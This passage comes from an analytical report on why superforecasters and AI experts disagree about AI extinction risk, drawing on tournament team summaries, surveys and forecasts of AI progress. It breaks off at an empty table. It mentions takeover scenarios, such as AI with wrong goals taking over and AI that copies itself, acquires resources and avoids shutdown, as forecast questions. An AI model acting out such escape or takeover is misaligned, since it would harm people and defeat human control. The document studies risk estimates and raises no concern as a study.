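Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten would raise their risk estimate if it happened, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Six of the 11 people in the concerned group would lower it. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and dangerous AI would have a lot in common, and would put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and about 14% if it didn't. Stella would put it at 1% if the growth happened and about 20% if it didn't, because a boom that people had managed to direct would show that they could control powerful systems.

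For people who reason like Stella, a high growth forecast can't be the reason for a high risk estimate. Both would have to come from something else, such as an expectation that AI will transform the world one way or another. However, the question's wording encouraged Stella's view by excluding production by AI outside human control, so anyone who assumed the growth also assumed that people still controlled the AI behind it.

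### Slow change, long arguments and trusted peers

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement was about more than AI. Skeptics tended to assume that inventing a technology, putting it to use and adapting society to it all take a long time. They also thought people would notice danger and respond. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned researchers was over the long chain of events needed for extinction.

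Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that both groups multiplied probabilities, but skeptics listed everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that must go right for it to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the skeptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the other group's gives a 3% chance of survival. Teshi called the skeptics' approach "default-success" and the other "default-failure". Multiplying probabilities doesn't establish which default is right, and people seemed to have chosen one before they began.

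A call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how hard the disagreement was to resolve. Blake thought AI capable of causing extinction was entirely possible, doubted that current safeguards were sufficient, and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Yet Blake estimated the risk of extinction at about one in a thousand, and Wesley couldn't see how these views fit together. Blake answered that the world is complicated, complications take time, and 2100 is soon. Wesley asked why nearly all unpredicted outcomes should turn out well for humans.

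Blake's low estimate seems to have come from a general expectation that detailed predictions fail and that humanity carries on, and evidently not from confidence that AI would stay weak. That expectation fits both a normalcy prior and distrust of long arguments. In the written discussion, Blake compared the case for AI catastrophe to earlier alarms about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug.

The groups' reactions to theory are more direct evidence that the skeptics distrust long arguments. If most people who had thought carefully about how to align AI's goals with human ones agreed by 2030 on a solution that should work in principle, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%. The METR finding, which concerns what AI systems can demonstrably do, would raise the skeptics' median tenfold.

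Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The skeptics' most informative question before 2030 was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the extinction risk at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this second question would not change their estimates if the researchers halved theirs. The median pair could expect to end up about 10% further apart after learning the answer to this second question, because the researchers would probably not change their minds and the concerned member would become more worried.

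It is reasonable to treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but as a result two groups can learn different things from the same news. Relying on peers this way doesn't show that people got their original views from their peers, since people also choose peers partly because they already agree with them.

None of these dispositions easily explains both the low AI forecasts and the low risk estimates. If the skeptics had strongly assumed that everything changes slowly, they should have given lower odds to a famous mathematical proof, but they gave it twice the concerned group's odds. They were more cautious than the concerned group about robots, economic growth and AI-written apps reaching the top of the charts. So they seem to have assumed that *society* changes slowly. That would lower their estimates of extinction risk, but it wouldn't make them underestimate AI scores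 on a mathematics test.

### What 22 people chosen for disagreement can show

The study can't measure how common any of these views are among superforecasters or AI experts. With 11 people in each group, even the medians are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for a median of 11 answers runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest. At the end of the debate, that was 0.0001% to 1.1% for the skeptics and 9% to 35% for the concerned group. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their participants, the order of most of the skeptics' cruxes changed so much that it was largely noise.

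Choosing people for extreme views on risk tends to exaggerate any difference that correlates with those views, so the large gaps on growth and on the date of AI dominance are weak evidence about causes. The small gaps on coding, mathematics and powerful AI by 2100 are more informative. If low expectations for AI were a major reason for low risk estimates, two groups this far apart on risk should also have been far apart on those questions.

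But the organizers also selected skeptics who had given good written reasons and worked well with others. That may have excluded the superforecasters who dismissed AI as hype, whose low risk estimates most plausibly came from low forecasts of AI progress. The debate also began soon after the release of GPT-4, about half a year after the tournament ended. Some skeptics may have expected much less from AI in 2022 and raised their forecasts since, so we can't tell from their 2023 views what produced their original estimates. Those views do show that thoughtful people can expect very capable AI this century and still put the risk of catastrophe near 0.1%.

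The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data package contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so anyone can check whether people within each group who expected less AI progress also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But with only 11 people in a group, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so an analysis could detect a very strong link but would probably miss a moderate one.

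## The reasons forecasters wrote down

The tournament's teams wrote down their reasons at the time, whereas the 2023 debate began too late to show what its skeptics had thought during the tournament. If doubts about AI progress led forecasters to give low estimates of extinction risk, those doubts should appear in what the teams wrote about extinction.

Each team had to summarize the main arguments from its discussions. Hadshar quotes the summaries of nine teams, numbered 336 to 344. The table sorts their reasons for expecting little risk from AI. The teams did not fill in the last two columns, which follow from what each reason assumes.

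| Reason | Teams | Would also lower forecasts of AI progress | Holds even for very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a breakthrough, because scaling up current methods won't be enough | 336, 337, 340, 341, 342 | Yes | No |
| Earlier predictions about AI failed | 336, 337, 340, 342 | Yes | No |
| Hackers, criminals and hostile states will hold AI back | 341 | Yes | No |
| Killing nearly everyone is too hard | 337, 338, 339, 341 | No | Partly |
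| People in remote places would survive | 338, 339, 342, 343, 344 | No | Mostly |
| AI would have no reason to kill people | 337 | No | Yes |
| People would fight back | 336, 337 | No | Up to a point |
| People will regulate AI or keep it away from weapons and other critical systems | 337, 338, 341, 344 | Only if the rules slow research | Up to a point |

Five teams doubted that AI would become advanced enough to be dangerous, and eight gave reasons why even advanced AI would not kill everyone. These counts are rough because Hadshar quotes examples, so a team may have made other arguments.

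### Doubts about AI progress

Team 337 called current AI research "a dead end for AGI". Team 340 thought that AGI would require at least one paradigm shift and that nobody could say when it would come. Team 336 recalled bold claims by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that had not come true.

Team 341 connected these doubts to extinction risk, arguing that "a catastrophe at this magnitude would likely only occur if we have AGI" and that many experts did not expect current methods to produce AGI. Participants gave this reasoning themselves, so low expectations for AI were at least part of the reason for some of the low estimates.

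If superforecasters gave lower odds of catastrophe because they expected advanced AI later, the ratio between the experts' forecasts and theirs should be largest in the early years. The experts' median for an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 7 times for 2050 and about 6 times for 2100, although the 2030 ratio rests on a superforecaster median of only 0.01%. But the ratio barely fell after 2050, even though the groups came close to agreeing that AGI would exist by 2100, so later arrival can't explain most of the gap that remained.

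The teams' doubts were also mostly about AGI, whereas the superforecasters' known errors were about test scores. Team 343 noted that AI built for particular domains had progressed much faster than many experts predicted, but said that this was not the same as AGI. A forecaster who held this view could have predicted high test scores and still given a low estimate of extinction risk.

At least one team had evidence for higher forecasts. Team 344 listed several impressive recent systems, including Google's Minerva, which solved mathematics problems. It also mentioned a tournament run by the company Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks and overestimated it on the only one related to safety. Other teams could have seen this evidence, because teams read each other's arguments in the last stage of their own tournament.

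### Reasons that allow for advanced AI

According to team 339, the most common argument against extinction was that it would be hard to kill all but 5,000 people. Team 344 pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. Team 343 argued that an AGI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to hunt down raccoons.

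The raccoon argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. Forecasters who were more worried answered that an AI could kill everyone without hunting anybody. Team 338 imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, and team 343 imagined one that cooled the planet to suit its computers.

Other reasons in this group do assume a limit on what AI can do. Team 336 expected the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers to attack an AI that was trying to take over mines and chip factories. Such an attack would lower the risk only if the AI weren't far stronger than all of them. Some reasons that seem to concern only human survival may therefore depend on doubts about superintelligence, which are forecasts of AI progress.

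The medians give a rough idea of how much the argument about remote survivors contributed to the gap. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives the chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill almost everyone. That chance is 0.38/2.13, or 18%, for superforecasters and 3/12, or 25%, for AI experts. On a log scale, this difference accounts for

ln(0.25 / 0.178) / ln(3 / 0.38) ≈ 0.16

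of the gap in extinction estimates. The most common argument against extinction therefore explains only about a sixth of the disagreement. Both groups could use it, and both apparently did.

Superforecasters also relied on it much less for AI than for nuclear war. Their medians imply that a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction about 2% of the time, compared with 18% for an AI catastrophe. They seem to have accepted that an AI, unlike nuclear bombs, might go on to kill the survivors.

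### One outlook or several reasons

If a forecaster's main reason for a low extinction estimate would hold even for very capable AI, learning more about AI progress should not change that estimate much. Such reasons were prominent, which suggests that many forecasters judged progress and danger separately.

However, a normalcy prior could make both kinds of reason persuasive, and team 337's summary describes people who accepted both. The team's "optimists" doubted that AI would develop as quickly as their teammates expected and questioned whether it would reach AGI at all. They also generally expected regulation and control to develop if AI became dangerous.

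This is what a normalcy prior would produce, but it comes from one team's summary, whose writer may have merged several people's views into one. The other summaries don't show who held which view. Team 341, for example, doubted current methods and also stressed how hard it would be to kill so many people. One person may have made both arguments, or two people who disagreed about AI progress may have made one each. Only the first case would suggest a link between the two judgments, and the summary doesn't show which occurred.

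The summaries also contain mistakes. Team 343 listed its scenario of an AI cooling the planet as a reason for a *lower* forecast.

### Forecasts of spending and efficiency

Forecasters in the tournament predicted how much the most expensive AI training run would cost and how efficiently AI systems would learn to recognize images, which are two of the inputs that scaling depends on. Hadshar converts these predictions into yearly growth rates and compares them with the rates Epoch AI used in its 2023 model of when transformative AI will arrive.

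| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Years for that spending to double | 1.1 to 2.4 | 6.6 to 11.2 | 3.9 to 12.5 |
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 62% to 347% | 23% to 58% | 41% to 70% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth does more than any other input to separate the three dates in the last row.

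The spending ranges are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI extended recent trends, while the tournament's figures are averages over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050 and exclude any jump before 2024. Growth of 91% a year can't last that long, because a single training run, starting from $60 million in 2023, would cost more than today's world economy by about 2045. But growth of 34% a year would bring the cost to only about $160 billion by 2050, and that rate is three times the superforecasters' highest.

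Teams gave many reasons for expecting little growth. Team 337 thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Team 336 saw technology companies cutting their budgets and expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold costs down. Some members of team 340 wondered whether "the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off". Several teams thought developers were running short of text to train on.

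Most of these are reasons to think that companies wouldn't spend more. A forecaster could accept them and still believe that scaling works. Only the arguments about limited text and diminishing returns are scaling skepticism in the strict sense.

Spending has since grown much faster than the superforecasters expected. The leaked cost of training GPT-4 already exceeded their median for 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026" that the total was set to rise by 77% in 2026. This money pays for data centers with many uses, so it doesn't measure the cost of a training run, but its growth is much closer to Epoch AI's range than to the tournament's.

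Team 341 dismissed an older trend because it implied that the largest experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which the team thought was more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. The team was right that no experiment would cost that much by then, but Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (October 2026).

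The efficiency forecasts were cautious too. The computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 72% a year in efficiency gains. The top of the superforecasters' range was only 58%. Team 337 argued that such rapid improvement is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. That argument would apply equally well to trends outside AI, so it fits a normalcy prior at least as well as it fits scaling skepticism.

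Doubts about spending were not enough to produce a low extinction estimate. The experts' range for spending growth overlaps the superforecasters' and starts slightly lower, yet the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters'. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the experts who answered the spending and efficiency questions specialized in fields other than AI or general existential risk.

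### What participants remembered

Many of Peter McCluskey's fellow superforecasters saw recent AI progress as hype. He attributed about half of the disagreement over AI's impact to disagreement about how powerful AI would become. That share is much larger than the 18% by which the gap in extinction estimates shrank when forecasters assumed AGI. Both figures could be right if much of the disagreement was about AI beyond human level. McCluskey was also talking about impact in general, which includes economic growth as well as extinction.

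McCluskey admitted being unprepared to argue that people were underrating AI. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, McCluskey estimated that the most general AI had overtaken about 10% of human thinking by 2022, up from less than 1% a decade earlier, but could not support this impression with solid evidence. The discussions also covered 59 questions, and according to Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

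Another participant, commenting under the Astral Codex Ten post, made the opposite complaint, that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their views. If so, some superforecasters may have suspected hype partly because the people arguing with them made a poor case.

Surveys before and after the tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters would have had little reason to do that if most of them had thought AI was largely hype.

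Several participants doubted how much thought went into the forecasts. One said only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a participant who had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast described teammates' notes as hasty and hard to read, and said feedback often took more than a week to arrive. People with bad experiences may be more likely to post comments, so these accounts don't show how common low effort was. One participant said the best discussions came in the later stages.

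Low effort makes the written reasons weaker evidence of how people reached their numbers. A biology expert said they had gone along with everyone else's forecasts on AI. Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument and filled in their own numbers. In such cases, both the forecast and the reasons given for it may have come from someone else.

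People can also choose a number first and look for reasons afterwards. One participant, who was neither an expert nor a superforecaster and soon dropped out, recalled finding it tedious to reword the same "overall skepticism about existential risk" for each question. This person would have given different reasons for AI, pathogens and nuclear war, though the same attitude lay behind them all. The comment is a clear example of one attitude lowering many risk estimates, but it doesn't cover forecasts of AI progress.

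The prizes for persuasive arguments may have widened the gap between forecasters' stated and real reasons, because they encouraged people to write whatever would convince others. A forecaster whose low estimate came from a vague sense that the world carries on would probably not have written that down, and might instead have given a more persuasive argument, such as the fact that two million people live in the Sahara.

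### Arguments on a podcast

People outside the tournament also give both kinds of reason. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast had said about AI. A September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes, up to March 2026.

Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their results. They labeled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. They marked a disagreement as a "root" if it would remain after another disagreement was settled.

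| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI would cause and what would happen in the future, and less about current facts or what would be desirable.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are one example. LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. One of their root disagreements was over a forecast of whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another was about cause and effect, specifically whether having many well-behaved AIs could make it possible to recover from one system's failure. The models classified four other disagreements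 as following from the one about gradual progress.

For LeCun and Yampolskiy, a forecast of AI progress was part of the argument about danger, as mediation requires. Across all the pairs, disagreement came more often from claims about cause and effect than from forecasts, which fits separate judgments somewhat better. But Koçak and colleagues do not report how many of the forecasts concerned AI's abilities, so their percentages don't show how much of the disagreement was due to mediation and how much to separate judgments.

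Two of the optimists' recurring arguments also match the division among the tournament teams. Ten speakers doubted progress, arguing that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI will lack the drives that evolution gave to animals because people design it, an argument that doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence arrives.

The study covers podcast guests rather than a sample of forecasters. Like the team summaries, it records the reasons people give, which may differ from the ones that formed their opinions. The models also had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, including about a third of the premises on cause and effect.

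The study offers little support for the idea that skeptics object to the length of the case for AI risk. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so the optimists' arguments were almost as long. The number of premises is only a rough guide, because a chain of five uncertain events is much weaker than five facts that all support the same conclusion.

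## Other forecasters, and what happened after AI beat the forecasts

Outside the tournament, some people expect fast AI progress and little danger, while others expect slow progress and great danger. AI has now passed most of the 2022 forecasts. If superforecasters thought extinction unlikely because they expected little AI progress, they should have become more worried.

### How many exceptions a shared cause allows

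A few people who expect fast AI progress but give low extinction estimates, or the reverse, don't prove that the two judgments are unrelated. If both judgments follow a bell curve across a large group (with extinction in log-odds) and have a correlation of *r*, the share of people above the median on one and below it on the other is arccos(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Correlation | Share holding one judgment without the other |
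|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |

Even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, about one person in three would be an exception. Exceptions are evidence against a strong link only if they make up close to half of a group that wasn't selected for its views. Researchers would need about 70 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 33% share of exceptions from the 50% expected with no link, and about 475 people to distinguish 44% from 50%.

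One exception is Joe Carlsmith, who thought advanced AI by 2070 was less likely than Good Judgment's superforecasters did, but put the risk of catastrophe five times as high. The typical skeptic in the 2023 debate was the opposite kind of exception, expecting powerful AI this century but seeing almost no risk of catastrophe. However, the organizers picked the skeptics for their low risk estimates.

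In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely, and a probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher odds of disaster (the correlation was −0.25). The years all fell between 2027 and 2045, while the risk estimates ran from 5% to 95%. The correlation would probably be stronger if the group had included people who expected AGI much later, such as in 2080.

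### Groups ranked by their AI forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from Hypermind in 2021 and added a personal forecast in July 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared these with forecasts from the tournament and from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions submitted by the public.

By the end of June 2023, AI had scored 69.6% on MATH, a little below Steinhardt's median forecast. Its MMLU score was a little above his median forecast and far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters expected. Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt.

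The tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's latest forecast as a stand-in for the result. A result should exceed a well-calibrated forecast's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus put the chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile at 25% for the MATH score and 50% for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU.

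The table sets Steinhardt's ranking beside each group's risk estimates for 2100. Metaculus's estimates, from September 2023, come from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*.

| Group | Rank on AI tests | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 1 | 6.16% | 3.39% (includes near-extinction) |
| Tournament AI experts | 2 | 12% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 3 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
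| Hypermind | 4 | None | None |

Groups that did better on the tests gave higher extinction estimates. But three groups would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the top two are almost tied. The order does not hold for catastrophe, where Metaculus gave about half the experts' figure.

Metaculus put the chance of near-extinction from nuclear war at 0.06%, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.07% for extinction, but its AI figure was nine times theirs. If Metaculus forecasters were more open to dramatic events in general, both of their figures should have been higher. The difference between the groups therefore seems specific to AI, and could come from expecting more progress or from beliefs about how AI will behave. *Is it so much to ask* reports a similar pattern in one person, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 50% from AI and 0.3% from nuclear war, but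 warned that the numbers were poorly thought out.

Metaculus's figures date from after the release of GPT-4. Its users choose which questions to answer, so people interested in AI may have made most of the forecasts.

Steinhardt also traced part of the superforecasters' error to Google's Minerva, which raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in the summer of 2022. The superforecasters had not anticipated Minerva, so in the tournament's first stage their 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%. The AI experts may have done better just because they heard about it in time. A participant in both contests suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had drawn uninformed forecasters toward low numbers. Forecasters could make either mistake whatever their general outlook on the world, and correcting it would give them little reason to reconsider the risk of human extinction.

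### Strong forecasters with high risk estimates

Not all good forecasters give low estimates of the danger from AI. Samotsvety, a small group with strong records on public forecasting sites, published its estimates in September 2022, while the tournament was still running. A few of its members are superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) gives separate figures for the five contributors who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined.

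| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| AI with the wrong goals takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

Samotsvety expected AGI sooner than the tournament's superforecasters did. It gave a 32% chance of AGI by 2042, while the superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 under nearly the same definition.

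That difference can't account for most of the disagreement about risk. When superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, they put extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe. Many people could survive an existential catastrophe, but even if only one in four killed everyone, Samotsvety's figure would imply a 9.5% chance of extinction, more than nine times the superforecasters' estimate.

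The disagreement within Samotsvety was also about how dangerous AGI would be. The whole group put the chance of a takeover at 25% and the five put it at 14%, which are odds of 0.333 and 0.163, a ratio of 2.05. Assuming AGI, the odds were 0.613 and 0.299, again a ratio of 2.05. The gap was therefore just as large when AGI was assumed, although the two questions describe slightly different disasters and five people are a very small sample. The five also thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole group did.

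Most members had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, and they discussed it over several weekly meetings. This may have informed them, or made their opinions more alike. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that the members had thought about AI for longer than the tournament's superforecasters and understood the technology better. The commenter also thought the two sets of questions were too different to compare exactly.

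The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median estimate from four leading AI models of a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, nearly six times the superforecasters' 2022 figure. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July, so forecasting skill doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate. When each model assumed faster AI progress than it expected, its estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. But the models learned from human writing, including decades of argument about AI risk, so their estimates aren't independent evidence.

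### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers and repeated almost all of the questions from a 2022 survey. In 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for a 50% chance was 2047. The median probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% both times.

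This supports the view that risk estimates don't depend on forecasts of progress, but less strongly than it appears to. The question about extinction set no deadline, so someone who expected the same AI 13 years sooner had little reason to raise their answer. Many people also answer in round numbers, which can hide a small change. And the respondents in the two years were mostly different people.

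AI researchers have continued to underestimate progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People can want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction, such as lost jobs or cyberattacks, so this result can't replace an estimate of the probability of extinction.

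### Superforecasters catch up with experts on AI progress

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The superforecasters' first forecasts were again too low. According to Todd, they and the public underestimated progress over the next 18 months more than AI experts did. For example, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

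Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, made the same mistake despite having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI scored 40% a year before that and 94% by September 2026. Todd had assumed that a recent acceleration might not last, and had overlooked that near the bottom of a test's scale, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. So people who take transformative AI seriously can still underestimate AI progress for technical reasons.

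In the spring of 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

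| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.50 | 7.86 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 7.89 | 8.06 |
| Median year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% | 62% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 69.8% | 57.5% |

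The same people gave the impact figures both times. Superforecasters raised their estimate about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the groups fell by half. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. This reversal may be partly because the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. The panel's superforecasters may also not be the same people who took part in the tournament.

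These superforecasters still expect AI to change society slightly less by 2040 than experts do, but they think a serious accident or attack is more likely. They are also more optimistic than experts about AI's overall effect. These views are consistent, because an event that costs $100 billion, such as a power grid failure, wouldn't prevent AI from doing more good than harm.

### How much should the extinction estimate rise?

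No group of superforecasters appears to have published a repeat estimate of extinction risk in 2025 or 2026. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the nearest question, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Its summary gives only the experts' medians.

The experts' estimates depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2% by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid, and 5% with no assumption about progress. The tournament's AI experts had said 12%, but the two groups were recruited differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

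Even with such a strong dependence, a large change in expected progress would have only a modest effect on the total. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%. If the total is 5%, the futures in between, which make up the other 49%, must carry a risk of about 4.4%. Now double the chance of rapid progress to 46% and shrink the others in proportion:

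0.46 × 10% + 0.34 × 4.4% + 0.20 × 2% ≈ 6.5%.

So a forecaster who doubled their estimate of the chance of rapid progress would raise their risk estimate by only 1.5 percentage points, which a small survey could easily miss. The inputs are rough because, as *A major flaw* (2025) points out, the question asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each one was.

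The tournament's superforecasters should move more in relative terms. Their closing-survey answers put the extinction risk at 1% with AGI by 2070, which they thought 13% likely, and implied about 0.11% without it. LEAP's experts now give about a 60% chance by 2065, since they put AGI before 2100 at 80% and three-quarters of that before 2065. If the tournament's superforecasters adopted 60% and kept their other beliefs, their extinction estimate would be

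0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%,

almost three times the original 0.225%. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so 60% is probably too high for the tournament's definition.

If the superforecasters estimated extinction risk again and gave a figure near 0.64%, that would fit the idea that their low capability forecast had been one step in the reasoning behind their first estimate. A much higher figure would suggest that their surprise at AI's progress had also weakened a more general assumption, such as the belief that dramatic predictions usually fail. If the estimate stayed near 0.2%, a general disposition might still be keeping it low, or the superforecasters might have found new reasons to think AGI safe.

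They would have had some reasons of this kind. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Governments have also begun to act. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the median superforecaster gives a 50% chance that a major government will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. So a superforecaster whose low estimate relied on slow social change and alert governments could conclude that those reasons had held up even though AI had progressed faster than expected.

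### What forecasters said they would do

As of early December 2026, no evaluator appears to have concluded that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled environment. That finding would have raised the 2023 skeptics' median risk estimate tenfold. The question stays open until the end of 2030, and evidence of only one of these abilities would not settle it.

However, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, which was the mathematical milestone in the same study. The median skeptic had put the risk at 0.12% if this happened, about the same as before. If the skeptics have reacted as they predicted, their estimates have barely changed, but no repeat estimates from the 22 people Rosenberg and colleagues studied seem to have appeared.

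For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters about epidemics caused by people, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts expected AI to reach that level no sooner than 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

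For these experts, a low forecast of AI progress contributed directly to a low risk estimate. Superforecasters and specialists gave broadly similar answers, so superforecasters don't always discount dangers from AI. The argument for this danger is also much shorter than the argument for extinction: a person uses AI to make a pathogen, and the pathogen spreads. Forecasters who distrust long arguments could accept this one and still reject the case for extinction.

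### Two people who changed their minds

In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

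Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will permanently lose control of AI in the very near term. Christiano had worried about AI for many years, so his view has changed mainly on how soon this might happen. This is how mediation would work in someone who already thought advanced AI was dangerous.

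Patel's case would be more useful for distinguishing between the accounts if it included estimates of extinction risk from before and after. No one has reported a change in Patel's view of that risk, but Patel may have revised it without saying so.

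## Studies that could tell a shared cause from separate judgments

To find out why the two judgments go together, researchers need both from the same people, along with a measure of their general outlook. Four studies could provide this. One needs only files already public, and another must wait until the tournament questions resolve in 2030. The table shows the result expected under each account.

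| Study | Common cause | Mediation | Separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
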